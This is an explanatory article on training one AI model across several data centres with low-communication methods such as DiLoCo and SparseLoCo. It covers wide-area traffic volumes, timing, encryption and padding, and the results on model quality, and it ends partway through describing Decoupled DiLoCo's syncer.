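# Low-communication distributed training and its effect on wide-area network exposure

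## Training one model at several sites, and what an outsider on the link can see

Low-communication distributed training is a family of methods for training a single AI model at several data centres that exchange data only occasionally. Large models normally train inside one data centre, on thousands of chips with very fast connections between them. When a developer splits the work between data centres, some of the traffic that would otherwise stay in the building travels over long-distance lines, often across land or through equipment that somebody else owns. Low-communication methods greatly reduce that traffic. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a simulation with eight data centres in which the required bandwidth fell from 198 to 0.84 gigabits per second.

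Anyone who runs or watches such a line will want to know what the pattern of the encrypted traffic reveals, what it takes to hide that pattern, and what happens to the training run when the line slows or breaks.

### What happens in a training step

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how it predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Training adjusts these numbers in many small steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model and measure how far its predictions were from the text that followed. They then compute the gradient, which is how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly. The optimizer, a fixed mathematical rule, converts the gradient into a small change to each parameter, and the next step begins with a new batch. *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*,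 an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describes a hypothetical run of about 1.8 million such steps, each taking roughly five seconds.

Most optimizers store information from earlier training steps, called the optimizer state. AdamW, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of past gradients and one of their squares, so its state holds twice as many numbers as the model itself. The optimizer state normally does not need to leave the data centre, but a data centre that has lost its copy may have to fetch it from another one.

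The gradient has one number for each parameter, however much text was in the batch. For training that splits only the data, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Communication Characteristics of Distributed Training*, give the traffic volume as the number of parameters times the precision, meaning the bytes used for each number. A model with one billion parameters and two bytes per number therefore produces 2 gigabytes of traffic at every step.

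### Why every site waits for the others

A site is a data centre, or a group of chips with fast internal links, that holds a full copy of the model. Papers also call sites islands, workers, replicas or learners. In data-parallel training, each site computes a gradient on a different part of the batch. The sites then exchange their gradients and average them, and each applies the average to its own copy, so all copies stay identical. The result is the same as if one site had processed the whole batch.

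The drawback is that no site can start the next step early. The average is incomplete until the last gradient has arrived, and a site that went ahead without it would end up with a different model from the rest. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) explains that a slowdown at one site delays the entire computation, and that a failure in principle forces the sites to replay the unfinished step. Developers can give weaker sites a smaller share of the batch so that all finish at about the same time, as Epoch AI assumes in its scenario, but this doesn't help when a site suddenly stalls, because it only corrects for predictable differences in speed.

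Inside a data centre the exchange is quick. *Agora* (2026) puts the links between chips in one machine at hundreds of gigabytes per second, and those between machines at tens. A business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 gigabytes per second, so at every step the 2 gigabytes from the example above would take 1.6 seconds, and a model a hundred times larger would take 160 seconds. Long-distance links slow the exchange mostly because of their limited bandwidth. Distance adds little delay, since light in fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre by Epoch AI's figures, or 5 milliseconds each way over 1,000 kilometres.

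Developers have other ways to divide a model, but most of them need constant, fast communication. The design in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) therefore keeps all the chips that share one copy of the model within a single data centre, or within one zone of it, and sends only the data-parallel exchange between data centres, because that exchange tolerates delay better. *GeoPipe* (2025) and *CrossPipe* (2025) instead deal with pipelines that place different layers of one model in different data centres. These pipelines also send intermediate results over the link, and the timing of their traffic is different.

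### Why developers put up with this

Developers train one model at several sites mainly to get enough electricity. Shilov (2026) cites cooling as well as power in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*. In the United States, according to Epoch AI, requests to connect a load of 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months, and the gas plant with the most spare capacity in its survey had about 800 megawatts to offer. Utilities also hesitate to build for one very large customer that might go bankrupt. Using several smaller sites in different grid regions avoids part of these problems. Land and planning permission are also reasons to use several sites, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*.

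Another reason to train across sites is that the available chips are already in different places. Cloud customers often cannot get a large block of GPUs in one region, as *CrossPipe* points out, and have to use what is available in several. Companies that own their chips have a similar problem on a larger scale. Douillard presents multi-site training as a way to use idle chips wherever they are, and to combine older and newer generations in one run.

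Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single large campus as long as they can find enough power for it, since extra sites bring more points of failure, more complicated engineering and permits from several authorities. Some multi-site runs also span only short distances. A cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs inevitably occupies several buildings, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, and nearby buildings can count as separate data centres. A cable between neighbouring buildings may never leave the operator's land, which gives an outsider far less opportunity to observe the traffic than a cable across three states.

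### The wide-area link and its encryption

The wide-area link is the long-distance connection between sites, usually optical fibre. Some companies lay their own. Others rent "dark" fibre, which a carrier has put in the ground and the customer lights with its own equipment. The firm in Lagonsin's report rents 12 strands of it from the carrier Zayo to connect two data centres 83 kilometres apart. Still others buy capacity on a shared line, where training competes with other people's traffic. *GeoPipe* treats this last arrangement as typical.

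The type of line affects who can watch the traffic. On a shared line, the carrier's routers forward the customer's packets and can routinely count them. On dark fibre, the carrier supplies only the glass, so anyone who wants to watch, including the carrier, has to attach a tap that diverts some of the light.

Two kinds of encryption are common on these lines. MACsec protects the cable between two neighbouring network devices and encrypts nearly everything on it, including the packets' internet (IP) addresses. Microsoft applies it by default to all Azure traffic between data centres to guard against wiretapping. The protection ends at the next router, which has to decrypt each packet to read the address and forward it, as the network vendor Aviatrix explains. IPsec works over longer stretches. A gateway at one site encrypts whole packets and wraps them in new ones addressed to a gateway at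 the other site, so the routers in between can read only the outer packets.

Private lines are not always encrypted. According to Microsoft's *Define network encryption requirements*, traffic on the company's ExpressRoute private connections is unencrypted unless the customer adds encryption, which a developer with a valuable model has good reason to do.

### What encryption hides and what it leaves

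Sound encryption prevents someone who copies all the traffic on the link from reading the gradients, the parameters or the training text. They can still observe the data moving between sites.

*Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013) defines traffic analysis as inferring information from the presence, absence, amount, direction, timing, packet size, composition or frequency of traffic flows, "even if flows are encrypted". It reserves the word "observer" for parties with at least tacit authorisation, such as a carrier, and calls a secret listener an eavesdropper. The two differ in law but can take the same measurements, so "observer" here means either.

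How much remains visible depends on where the observer sits:

| | Tap on a fibre with MACsec | Carrier that forwards an IPsec tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the updates | Hidden | Hidden |
| Volume and timing | Visible | Visible |
| Direction | Visible, with a tap on the strand for each direction | Visible |
| Endpoints | The two ends of the cable; IP addresses hidden | The two gateways; addresses behind them hidden |
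| Outages | Visible as silence | Visible as silence |

Both observers in the table see only a single stream of traffic between the sites, which combines training updates with backups, copies of datasets and perhaps requests from the users of some other product. This is realistic. In *Aggregation and Fragmentation Mode for Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)*, an internet standard for disguising traffic patterns, Hopps expects that a typical tunnel between two sites might carry all of the users' traffic.

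An observer who can tell flows apart can learn much more. A flow is the series of packets that belongs to one connection between two machines. Someone who controls a router where MACsec ends, for instance, can read the addresses on each packet even if a second layer of encryption still protects the content. They can then ignore the backup traffic and study only the connections between the training machines.

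As an invented example, suppose the link carries 50 gigabits per second of other traffic, which varies by 10 in either direction. In the merged tunnel, a training exchange at 200 gigabits per second stands out, but one at 2 gigabits per second is hidden by the fluctuations, at least to an observer who looks at one exchange at a time. An observer of separate flows would see both equally well. An experiment on separate flows is therefore weak evidence about a merged tunnel until somebody repeats it there.

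Li and colleagues measured the traffic of ordinary training jobs and found a regular pattern of sending and silence that repeated at every step, with volumes they could calculate in advance. The volumes varied from step to step in mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only some of their parts. That variation came from traffic between the parts, though, which would stay inside a site that holds a full copy of the model. The jobs were small (at most 32 GPUs and 3 billion parameters) and ran within one cluster, and the researchers were studying performance with full access to the machines. Their result makes it plausible that the exchange between sites has a recognisable shape, but it does not show whether an outsider could pick that shape out of a busy tunnel.

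### Average rate, peak rate and padding

A link's average rate is the volume it carries divided by the time. Its peak rate is the highest rate over some short interval, and the length of that interval has to be stated because a burst that lasts a tenth of a second looks ten times weaker when traffic is counted once per second.

A site that sends 100 gigabits within one second, once every 100 seconds, has a peak rate of 100 gigabits per second and an average rate of 1. If it spreads the same total evenly over the 100 seconds, both rates are 1, and there are no longer any pauses to reveal the rhythm.

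An operator who cannot spread the traffic can disguise it with padding. NIST's glossary entry *Traffic Flow Confidentiality (TFC) Padding* describes this as dummy data that obscures the length and frequency of real transmissions. In the strict form, constant-rate padding, the link always carries traffic at the same rate, however much of it is real. In the scheme that Hopps specifies, the tunnel sends packets of one fixed size at a fixed rate, filling them with real data when some is waiting and with padding otherwise. Once the packets are encrypted, an outsider cannot tell real data from padding.

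A higher tunnel rate delivers updates sooner but requires more dummy data. If the operator in the example sets the tunnel to 100 gigabits per second, each update still arrives within a second, but 99% of what the link carries is dummy data. At 1 gigabit per second there is no dummy data, but each update takes 100 seconds to arrive. The operator also has to guarantee the chosen bandwidth. Hopps allows the fixed-rate mode only on paths that the user fully controls, since a tunnel that never slows down can crowd out other traffic on a congested line. Padding does not hide the two endpoints, nor does it hide an outage, because a cut cable carries no dummy data either.

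### Less traffic and burstier traffic

Training with rare exchanges reduces total traffic, but only some methods make the traffic burstier. In plain DiLoCo, each site trains alone for a number of steps, H, between exchanges. This cuts total traffic by a factor of H but does not lower the peak rate, as *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* states. The traffic is burstier because the bursts are as large as before and the silences between them are longer. Later variants send the model in pieces at different moments, which also lowers the peak, so their traffic can be both lighter and smoother.

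## How local updates cut the traffic between sites

Many low-communication methods build on DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained language models across several simulated sites that exchanged data once every 500 steps. The resulting models were about as good as those trained with an exchange at every step.

### One round of DiLoCo

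A round runs as follows:

1. All sites start with the same parameters.
2. Each site trains alone on its own share of the data for H inner steps, normally with AdamW.
3. Each site subtracts its final parameters from the ones it started with.
4. The sites send these differences over the wide-area link and average them. The average is the outer gradient.
5. A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, uses the outer gradient to update the parameters from the start of the round.
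6. Every site replaces its own parameters with the result and begins the next round.

In symbols, θ stands for the shared parameters at the start of the round, θᵢ for the parameters of site i after its H inner steps, and k for the number of sites:

| Quantity | Equation |
|---|---|
| Difference at site i | Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ |
| Outer gradient | Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / k |
| New momentum | v′ = βv + Δ |
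| New shared parameters | θ′ = θ − α(Δ + βv′) |

The last two rows are Nesterov momentum. The momentum v is a running sum of past outer gradients that gives older ones less weight. Douillard and colleagues set the outer learning rate α to 0.7 and the momentum factor β to 0.9. With α = 1 and β = 0, the new parameters would be the average of the sites' parameters.

In a simple example, two sites train a model with one parameter, which starts at 10. After H inner steps, site A has moved the parameter to 9.6 and site B to 9.8. The outer gradient is the average of the differences, 0.4 and 0.2, which is 0.3. There is no momentum yet, so v′ is also 0.3, and the outer step is 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.399. Both sites begin the second round at 9.601, whereas plain averaging would have put them at 9.7.

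In the second round, A lowers the parameter by 0.2 and B by 0.1. The outer gradient is 0.15, the momentum grows to 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.42, and the outer step is about 0.37. This brings the parameter to 9.231, well below the 9.401 and 9.501 that the two sites had reached. Momentum makes the outer steps larger when the sites' updates keep pointing in the same direction. If the outer gradient stayed the same for many rounds, each outer step would approach seven times that gradient (0.7 divided by 1 − 0.9), while changes that reverse from round to round would largely cancel.

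Only step 4 needs the wide-area link, unless a central server does the averaging, in which case step 6 also needs it to send the new parameters back. Sites that average among themselves all end up with the same outer gradient, so each can compute the outer step, including momentum, on its own. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) points out that the sites never exchange AdamW's state. Each site keeps its own state between rounds. Sending it as well would triple the amount of data exchanged.

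*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* traces the idea of training copies separately and occasionally averaging them to 1993. In 2017, federated averaging applied it to training on mobile phones without collecting their owners' data. Much the same procedure is also called local SGD, after stochastic gradient descent, the simplest optimizer. Federated learning researchers later replaced the plain average with an outer optimizer, and DiLoCo combined that structure with AdamW and a much larger H. Most earlier work had communicated at least every 20 steps, according to Douillard and colleagues, and one large study of image classifiers had concluded that local SGD had problems at scale.

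### Fewer exchanges of the same size

Each difference Δᵢ summarises H steps of training but, like an ordinary gradient, contains only one number per parameter. The one-billion-parameter model from the previous section therefore still produces 2 gigabytes per exchange.

DiLoCo reduces the number of exchanges between sites by synchronizing once every H steps instead of at every step. Over 3,000 training steps with two sites, data-parallel training sends 3,000 × 2 = 6,000 gigabytes in each direction. DiLoCo sends 100 × 2 = 200 gigabytes with H = 30, and 6 × 2 = 12 gigabytes with H = 500. The total falls by a factor of H, but the peak rate stays the same.

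### Fewer bits for each value

To make each exchange smaller, the sites have to send less than the full difference. With quantization, they round every value to one of a few levels and send only that level's number. Four bits can distinguish 16 levels, two bits can distinguish four, and one bit can distinguish two.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* tests this on a model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 26 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) under simulated hardware failures. Compared with 16 bits per value, 4 bits raised validation loss (the average prediction error on text kept out of training) by 0.09%, 2 bits by 32% and 1 bit by 83%. The average score on text benchmarks barely changed at 4 bits, from 55.4 to 55.3, but dropped to 42.6 at 2 bits. Scores on all seven image benchmarks fell at 4 bits, and their average went from 36.6 to 34.4, so the fourfold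 saving may slightly reduce the model's quality.

Sparsification goes further and leaves most values out. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) introduced SparseLoCo, which divides each parameter matrix into 64-by-64 blocks and sends only the largest changes in each block, rounded to 2 bits. With a technique called error feedback, each site keeps its unsent changes in a buffer, reduces the buffer by 5% every round, and adds it to its next difference. A steady change of 0.01 per round may be too small to send at first, but the unsent total grows to almost 0.02 after two rounds and 0.045 after five, until it is large enough to send.

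In SparseLoCo, the buffer also replaces the outer momentum. Adding sparsification to DiLoCo while keeping the momentum made the models much worse when few values were sent. The researchers suspect that the momentum kept repeating the few large changes that were sent.

In a comparison using a model with 512 million parameters, eight sites and H = 15, data-parallel training reached a loss of 2.69 and DiLoCo with 8-bit values reached 2.76. SparseLoCo reached 2.70 while sending about 3% of the values, which reduced each site's message from 512 megabytes to 17. When it sent under 1% of the values, the message shrank to 5 megabytes and the loss rose to 2.79.

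In these experiments, 2 bits worked as well as 32, and only the 1-bit setting failed, with a loss of 4.79. Google's test found a 32% penalty at 2 bits, but it used a different method. Sarfi and colleagues credit error feedback for the success at 2 bits, because it carries rounding errors into the next round instead of losing them. The number of bits needed therefore depends on the rest of the algorithm.

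The two savings also interfere with each other. Sarfi and colleagues found that the best share of values to send rises with H, presumably because a longer round changes more parameters by a meaningful amount, so a developer who doubles H may have to send a larger message each round.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Every 30 steps, each participant sent 64 values from each block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position in the block. Each participant therefore sent about 2 gigabytes per round, compared with 144 gigabytes for the full difference at 16 bits per value.

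The reported compression of more than 146 times matches a comparison with 32-bit values. Compared with the 16-bit values that many training runs exchange, the compression is about 73 times. Each participant's download also grows with the number of participants, because they all select different values and each must download every other participant's message separately.

The finished model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and 65.5 for LLM360 K2, both trained in ordinary clusters. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6, below LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3 and K2's 82.9. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of SparseLoCo, because the three models were trained on different data and the older two on more of it. But it does show that a model of this size can be trained successfully with very little communication.

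For the one-billion-parameter model with two sites and 3,000 steps, the savings combine as follows. The figures are calculations, with the Covenant-72B settings in the last row:

| Method | Exchanges | Sent per site and exchange | Total sent per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel, 16 bits | 3,000 | 2 GB | 6,000 GB |
| DiLoCo, H = 30, 16 bits | 100 | 2 GB | 200 GB |
| DiLoCo, H = 500, 16 bits | 6 | 2 GB | 12 GB |
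| DiLoCo, H = 30, 4 bits | 100 | 0.5 GB | 50 GB |
| SparseLoCo, H = 30 | 100 | 0.027 GB | 2.7 GB |

### Why a larger H makes the sites drift apart

In the first inner step of a round, all sites compute their gradients from identical parameters. Each site then updates its parameters using its own batch of text, so from the second step on, the sites compute gradients from slightly different parameters. These differences compound, so more inner steps leave the sites' parameters further apart. Adding sites makes the problem worse, because developers usually divide a fixed batch among them and a smaller batch gives a noisier gradient.

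When the sites average their changes, part of their work cancels out. Suppose site A has changed two parameters by 3 and 3, and site B has changed them by 3 and −3. The average is 3 and 0. Only the movement the sites had in common remains, and the average is only about 70% as long as either site's own change.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that in real training, the differences from separate sites are almost at right angles to each other, except in the part of the model that represents individual tokens. The average of eight such differences is therefore only about 35% as long as each one. Averaging also produces parameters that none of the sites reached. These usually work well while the sites' parameters are close together, but a longer round makes this less certain. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*,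 describe the result as an averaged update less aligned with the one that tightly synchronised training would have produced.

### What the savings cost in model quality

In the original experiment, exchanging updates less often did not appear to reduce the model's quality. Douillard and colleagues first trained a model of 150 million parameters in the normal way for 24,000 steps. They then continued across eight sites for 64,000 steps, exchanging updates every 500 steps, or 128 times in all. Each site trained on a different kind of text. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, against 15.30 for data-parallel training with the same amount of data and computation. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, and lower is better; a rise of 0.03 in loss is a rise of about 3% in perplexity.

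Training at a single site for eight times as many steps used the same data and computation and reached a better perplexity, 14.72, but took eight times as long. Perplexity was only 2.9% higher at H = 1,000 than at H = 50. None of the models had more than 400 million parameters, so the experiment did not show how the method would perform at a useful size.

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, took up that question by fitting scaling laws, formulas that predict the loss of large models from the results of small ones. They trained models from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight sites and H = 30, and adjusted the settings separately for each combination. They then tested the predicted settings on models with 4 and 10 billion parameters. The table gives the loss relative to data-parallel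 training on the same number of tokens:

| Parameters | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.18% | +0.18% | not run |
| 10 billion | −0.19% | +0.29% | not run |

Adding sites lowers model quality, but less so for larger models. From 2.4 billion parameters upwards, training across two sites even beat data-parallel training. Splitting the work did not cause this improvement, since a single site that applied the outer step to its own progress every 30 steps did as well as two sites at 10 billion parameters, with a loss of 2.086 against 2.090 for data-parallel training. The outer momentum seems to be useful in itself, and dividing the run between two sites appears to have done practically no harm to quality.

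For four sites, the trend is less encouraging than the formulas suggest. Charles and colleagues fit the loss as 18.129 × N^(−0.0953) for data-parallel training and 19.762 × N^(−0.0992) for four sites, where N is the number of parameters. The curves cross at roughly 4 billion parameters, above which training across four sites should give the lower loss. In the actual runs, its loss was still higher at both 4 billion and 10 billion parameters. The 0.3% gap is small, but it shows no sign of disappearing in these two runs.

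Google's later results with eight sites are more favourable. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for data-parallel training, and the two methods were level on image benchmarks. Decoupled DiLoCo adds several refinements to plain DiLoCo and exchanges each part of the model every 24 steps.

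Charles and colleagues tried values of H from 1 to 300. Exchanging at every step gave the worst result, so DiLoCo with H = 1 is not the same as data-parallel training. Above H = 1, the loss rose with H, but more slowly for larger models. For a small model of 178 million parameters trained across eight sites, Horoi and colleagues report a loss of 2.950 at H = 30, 2.957 at 60, 2.976 at 120 and 3.008 at 240. Going from H = 30 to 240 cut the traffic to an eighth and increased perplexity by about 6%. Doubling H from 30 to 60 increased it by less than 1%, so the first cuts in traffic raise perplexity much less than the later ones.

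DiLoCo also tolerates larger batches than data-parallel training. Larger batches need fewer steps to cover the same data, which reduces the number of exchanges a little further.

### The nanochat dispute

A low loss after this first phase, called pretraining, does not guarantee a useful chatbot, so developers train the model further on conversations and instructions. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) followed a model of about 550 million parameters through all these phases, using nanochat, a small open-source program for building a chatbot from start to finish. Eight workers synchronized every 100 steps in pretraining and every 30 afterwards.

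After pretraining, the DiLoCo model was moderately worse than the normal model, scoring 0.179 against 0.207 on nanochat's combined benchmark. The gap was much wider after the first round of conversation training. The normal model scored 33% on MMLU, while the DiLoCo model scored 25%, the same as guessing on four-option questions. On the combined score for chat models, the normal model scored 0.106 and the DiLoCo model 0.019. The researchers then used ordinary data-parallel training for the later phases of the DiLoCo-pretrained model, but it did no better. They concluded that the separate training had damaged the model's internal representations in a way that later training could not repair.

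Google DeepMind replied in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* with a test on 5-billion-parameter models given the same further training. The DiLoCo model's performance did not collapse. It scored higher than the data-parallel model on school mathematics problems (35.4 against 23.8) and programming (22.6 against 22.0), but lower on a harder version of MMLU (18.6 against 21.4). Google DeepMind argues that the nanochat model was already worse after pretraining, and that later training does not close such a gap.

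The size of that first gap supports DeepMind. Acker and colleagues report a difference in pretraining loss of 0.15 to 0.20, which they regard as consistent with the scaling laws. However, Charles and colleagues measured a difference of only 0.045 for a model with 550 million parameters trained across eight sites. The two groups used different data and different values of H, but the effect of H in the figures from Horoi and colleagues is far too small to explain a gap three or four times as large, so something in the nanochat setup was probably poorly tuned.

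It is still uncertain whether a worse loss alone can cause such a collapse. Acker and colleagues could have stopped a data-parallel run early, at the same loss as the DiLoCo model, and trained both models on conversations, but they did not. If both had collapsed, the loss would be the cause, and if only the DiLoCo model had, their theory of damaged representations would have much stronger support. DeepMind's models were too different to answer the question. Developers therefore have reason to test a model after conversation training before trusting its pretraining loss.

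### Better ways to merge

Work in 2026 has tried to recover the quality lost in averaging. Google's method averages the lengths and directions of the sites' differences separately, so the result does not shrink as sites are added. With 16 sites and a 2-billion-parameter model, using this method for everything except the token representations raised the average text score from 52.7 to 54.5 and the image score from 28.2 to 33.6. The method adds negligible traffic.

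Horoi and colleagues borrowed a technique for combining models that different people have fine-tuned. The averaged update to a matrix of parameters can be broken down into independent directions, and a few strong ones usually dominate. Their method, IsoLoCo, gives every direction the same strength. With eight sites, it lowered the loss of the 178-million-parameter model from 2.950 to 2.889, close to the 2.881 of data-parallel training. With 128 sites, the loss fell from 3.355 to 3.160, and for a billion-parameter model with eight sites, it fell from 2.450 to 2.421. The method adds no traffic because the calculation takes place after the averaging.

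However, its advantage over DiLoCo shrank as the link was used less, from 0.061 at H = 30 to 0.017 at H = 240. Google also tried the underlying technique, and it did worse than ordinary averaging. Google's researchers suggest this may be because such techniques were designed for models that have trained separately for a long time, whereas their system merges a small part of the model at almost every step.

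## How fragments, overlap and asynchrony change the timing of the traffic

The number and size of the exchanges determine how much data crosses the wide-area link, while the timing depends on whether a site sends the whole model at once or in pieces, and on how long it can keep training before it needs the result of an exchange. The examples below use the one-billion-parameter model from earlier, which needs 2 gigabytes for a full exchange at 16 bits per value. They set H to 24, the value in Google's Decoupled DiLoCo experiments, and count traffic in one direction.

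### The rhythm of plain DiLoCo

*Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) measured the training traffic of a model with 145 billion parameters and found the same regular pattern of sending and silence that Li and colleagues found in small training jobs. That traffic would stay inside a site, though. The wide-area link of a data-parallel run carries only the gradient exchange, which in the example is one burst of 2 gigabytes per step.

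Plain DiLoCo leaves the link silent for 24 steps and then sends the same 2 gigabytes in a single burst, while the sites stop training and wait. Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *LACCO*, timed this cycle for a model with 500 million parameters, four sites and H = 30. The last column is a calculation from their measurements:

| Link speed | Training, link silent | Exchange, training stopped | Share of the round with traffic |
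|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 gigabits per second | 51.6 s | 49.4 s | 49% |
| 1 gigabit per second | 51.6 s | 24.8 s | 32% |
| 5 gigabits per second | 51.6 s | 5.3 s | 9% |

A faster link shortens the burst and raises its peak, but the silence lasts as long as before.

The gap in traffic is even longer at a site that has to wait for slower ones. *HALoS* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined a setup with four regions and 16 groups of chips of unequal speed. Under DiLoCo, the groups spent 47.5% of their time stalled.

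### Sending the model in fragments

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, divided the model's parameters into fixed fragments that the sites exchange separately. The sites still exchange each fragment every H steps, but they exchange different fragments at different times. With H = 100 and two fragments, they exchange the first after steps 100, 200 and 300, and the second after steps 150, 250 and 350. The sites send the same total volume as in plain DiLoCo, but in twice as many bursts, each half the size.

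Most of a language model is a stack of similar layers, and the researchers settled on three layers per fragment. A 24-layer model then has eight fragments, which cuts its peak traffic to an eighth. They keep fragments at three layers as models grow, so a 108-layer model would have 36. The three layers come from different depths of the model, which gave slightly better results than using three neighbouring layers.

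In the largest Streaming DiLoCo comparison, a model with a billion parameters trained on 250 billion tokens reached the same loss as data-parallel training, 2.45, while exchanging 11 terabytes instead of 4,418. This 400-fold saving comes from synchronizing each fragment every 100 steps (H = 100) instead of every step, and from rounding values to 4 bits. Splitting the model into fragments only changes when the data moves, so it doesn't contribute to the saving.

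How evenly it moves depends on where the developer cuts the model. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* compares three strategies:

- **Layer fragmentation** groups whole layers, as Streaming DiLoCo does, and puts everything outside them into one extra fragment. When there are fewer fragments than steps in a round, some steps have no exchange. A model with two layers has three fragments, so with H = 5 the link is silent in two of every five steps.
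- **Tensor fragmentation** cuts the model into its individual tensors, the separate blocks of numbers that make up a layer, and deals them out to the fragments in turn. There are enough tensors to send a fragment at every step, but the fragments can differ greatly in size.
- **Balanced tensor fragmentation** sorts the tensors from largest to smallest and puts each one into whichever fragment is smallest at that moment.

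The third method is quick but doesn't always find the best split. For example, it divides five tensors of sizes 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 into two fragments of sizes 7 and 5, although 6 and 6 is possible. A 1969 result guarantees that the largest fragment is never more than 4/3 of the smallest possible maximum.

Even with that guarantee, fragments can differ greatly in size, because tensors are kept whole and the fragment holding the largest tensor must be at least as large as that tensor. In Google's models, the largest tensor is the embedding table, which holds the numbers that represent individual tokens. Under all three strategies, it has a fragment to itself that is much larger than the rest. Suppose the table accounts for 200 million of the example's billion parameters. Its fragment is then 400 megabytes, while the other 23 are about 70 megabytes each, so the link carries one message per round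 that is almost six times the usual size. Google's researchers also tried splitting individual tensors, which would remove this peak, but decided against it because it complicated the code and made debugging harder.

The choice of strategy hardly affected the quality of a 2-billion-parameter model. Balanced fragments scored 54.4 on text benchmarks and 37.6 on image benchmarks, layer fragments scored 55.3 and 35.5, and unbalanced tensors scored 55.4 and 35.8. The researchers therefore based their choice on traffic and used balanced fragments.

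### Letting the result arrive late

Fragments alone still make the sites wait, though for less time at each exchange. Streaming DiLoCo avoids the wait with overlap:

1. A site sends its difference for one fragment.
2. It carries on training the whole model, including that fragment, for a fixed number of steps.
3. When the average arrives, the site applies the outer optimizer to the fragment's last synchronized parameters.
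4. It mixes the result with its own current version of the fragment, for instance by averaging the two.

With overlap, the result is slightly out of date by the time the site uses it. Douillard and colleagues found that the loss rose by less than 0.2% with an overlap of up to ten steps. In their simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model, overlaps longer than five steps did little more to reduce waiting, so they recommend five as the limit. Two sites could also use different overlaps, which helps when one has slower chips.

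If training stops during an exchange, the operator wants the exchange to finish as fast as the link allows. With overlap, training continues while a fragment is sent, so the transfer can take several training steps. The operator can therefore use a slower link or limit the sending rate, which makes the burst longer and lowers its peak rate. On a fast link with no rate limit, though, the fragment still crosses in a short burst, and the link is then idle until the next one.

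Other methods let the exchange take a whole round. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (Kale, Douillard and Donchev, 2025) describes sending the outer gradient while the sites train through the next round. In the simplest version, Delayed DiLoCo, each site applies the average from the previous round. The Eager version keeps that old average but replaces the site's own contribution with its new one. This new contribution makes up half of the update with two sites, but only a sixteenth with 16. Each site also applies a slightly different update, so the sites' parameters drift apart.

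LACCO keeps two versions of the model and trains them alternately, H steps at a time. While the sites train one version, they send the other's outer gradient over the link. All sites apply the same average, so their copies of the model match after each outer update. In tests on a 134-million-parameter model with 16 sites, plain DiLoCo reached a loss of 3.143, LACCO 3.154, Delayed DiLoCo 3.353 and Eager DiLoCo 3.445. With two sites, Eager DiLoCo was slightly better than LACCO.

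The same algorithm can produce very different traffic on different links. In Kopyshevskiy and colleagues' timings, a LACCO round lasted about 53 seconds at every link speed. At 0.5 gigabits per second, the exchange took 49.4 seconds, so the link was in use about 92% of the time. At 5 gigabits per second, it took 5.3 seconds, and the link was idle for the other 90% of the round.

Overlap can only hide an exchange that takes no longer than the computation. *GeoMesh* (2026) calculates that with uncompressed 32-bit exchanges, the sites would still have waited between 37.4 and 83.4 seconds per round at every scale in the study, even in the best case, where they compute without interruption during the transfer. Under these conditions the link is almost never silent, and compression is the remaining way to shorten the wait.

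### Sites that never wait for each other

In Streaming DiLoCo, the sites still have to keep pace with one another, so one stalled site eventually stops them all. Decoupled DiLoCo removes this dependence by putting a syncer between the sites. The syncer keeps the shared parameters and the outer optimizer's state, and runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips. Training then works as follows:

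1. Each site trains continuously. After every inner step, it sends the syncer a short message with its step number and, for each fragment, the number of steps and tokens it has processed since the fragment's last update.
2. When a fragment's turn comes, the syncer waits until a minimum number of sites, the quorum, have reported.
3. The syncer fetches the fragment from the sites that have reported and leaves out the rest.
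4. It merges these copies, applies the outer optimizer and sends the new fragment to every connected site.
5. Each site overwrites its own copy when the new one arrives, and keeps training.

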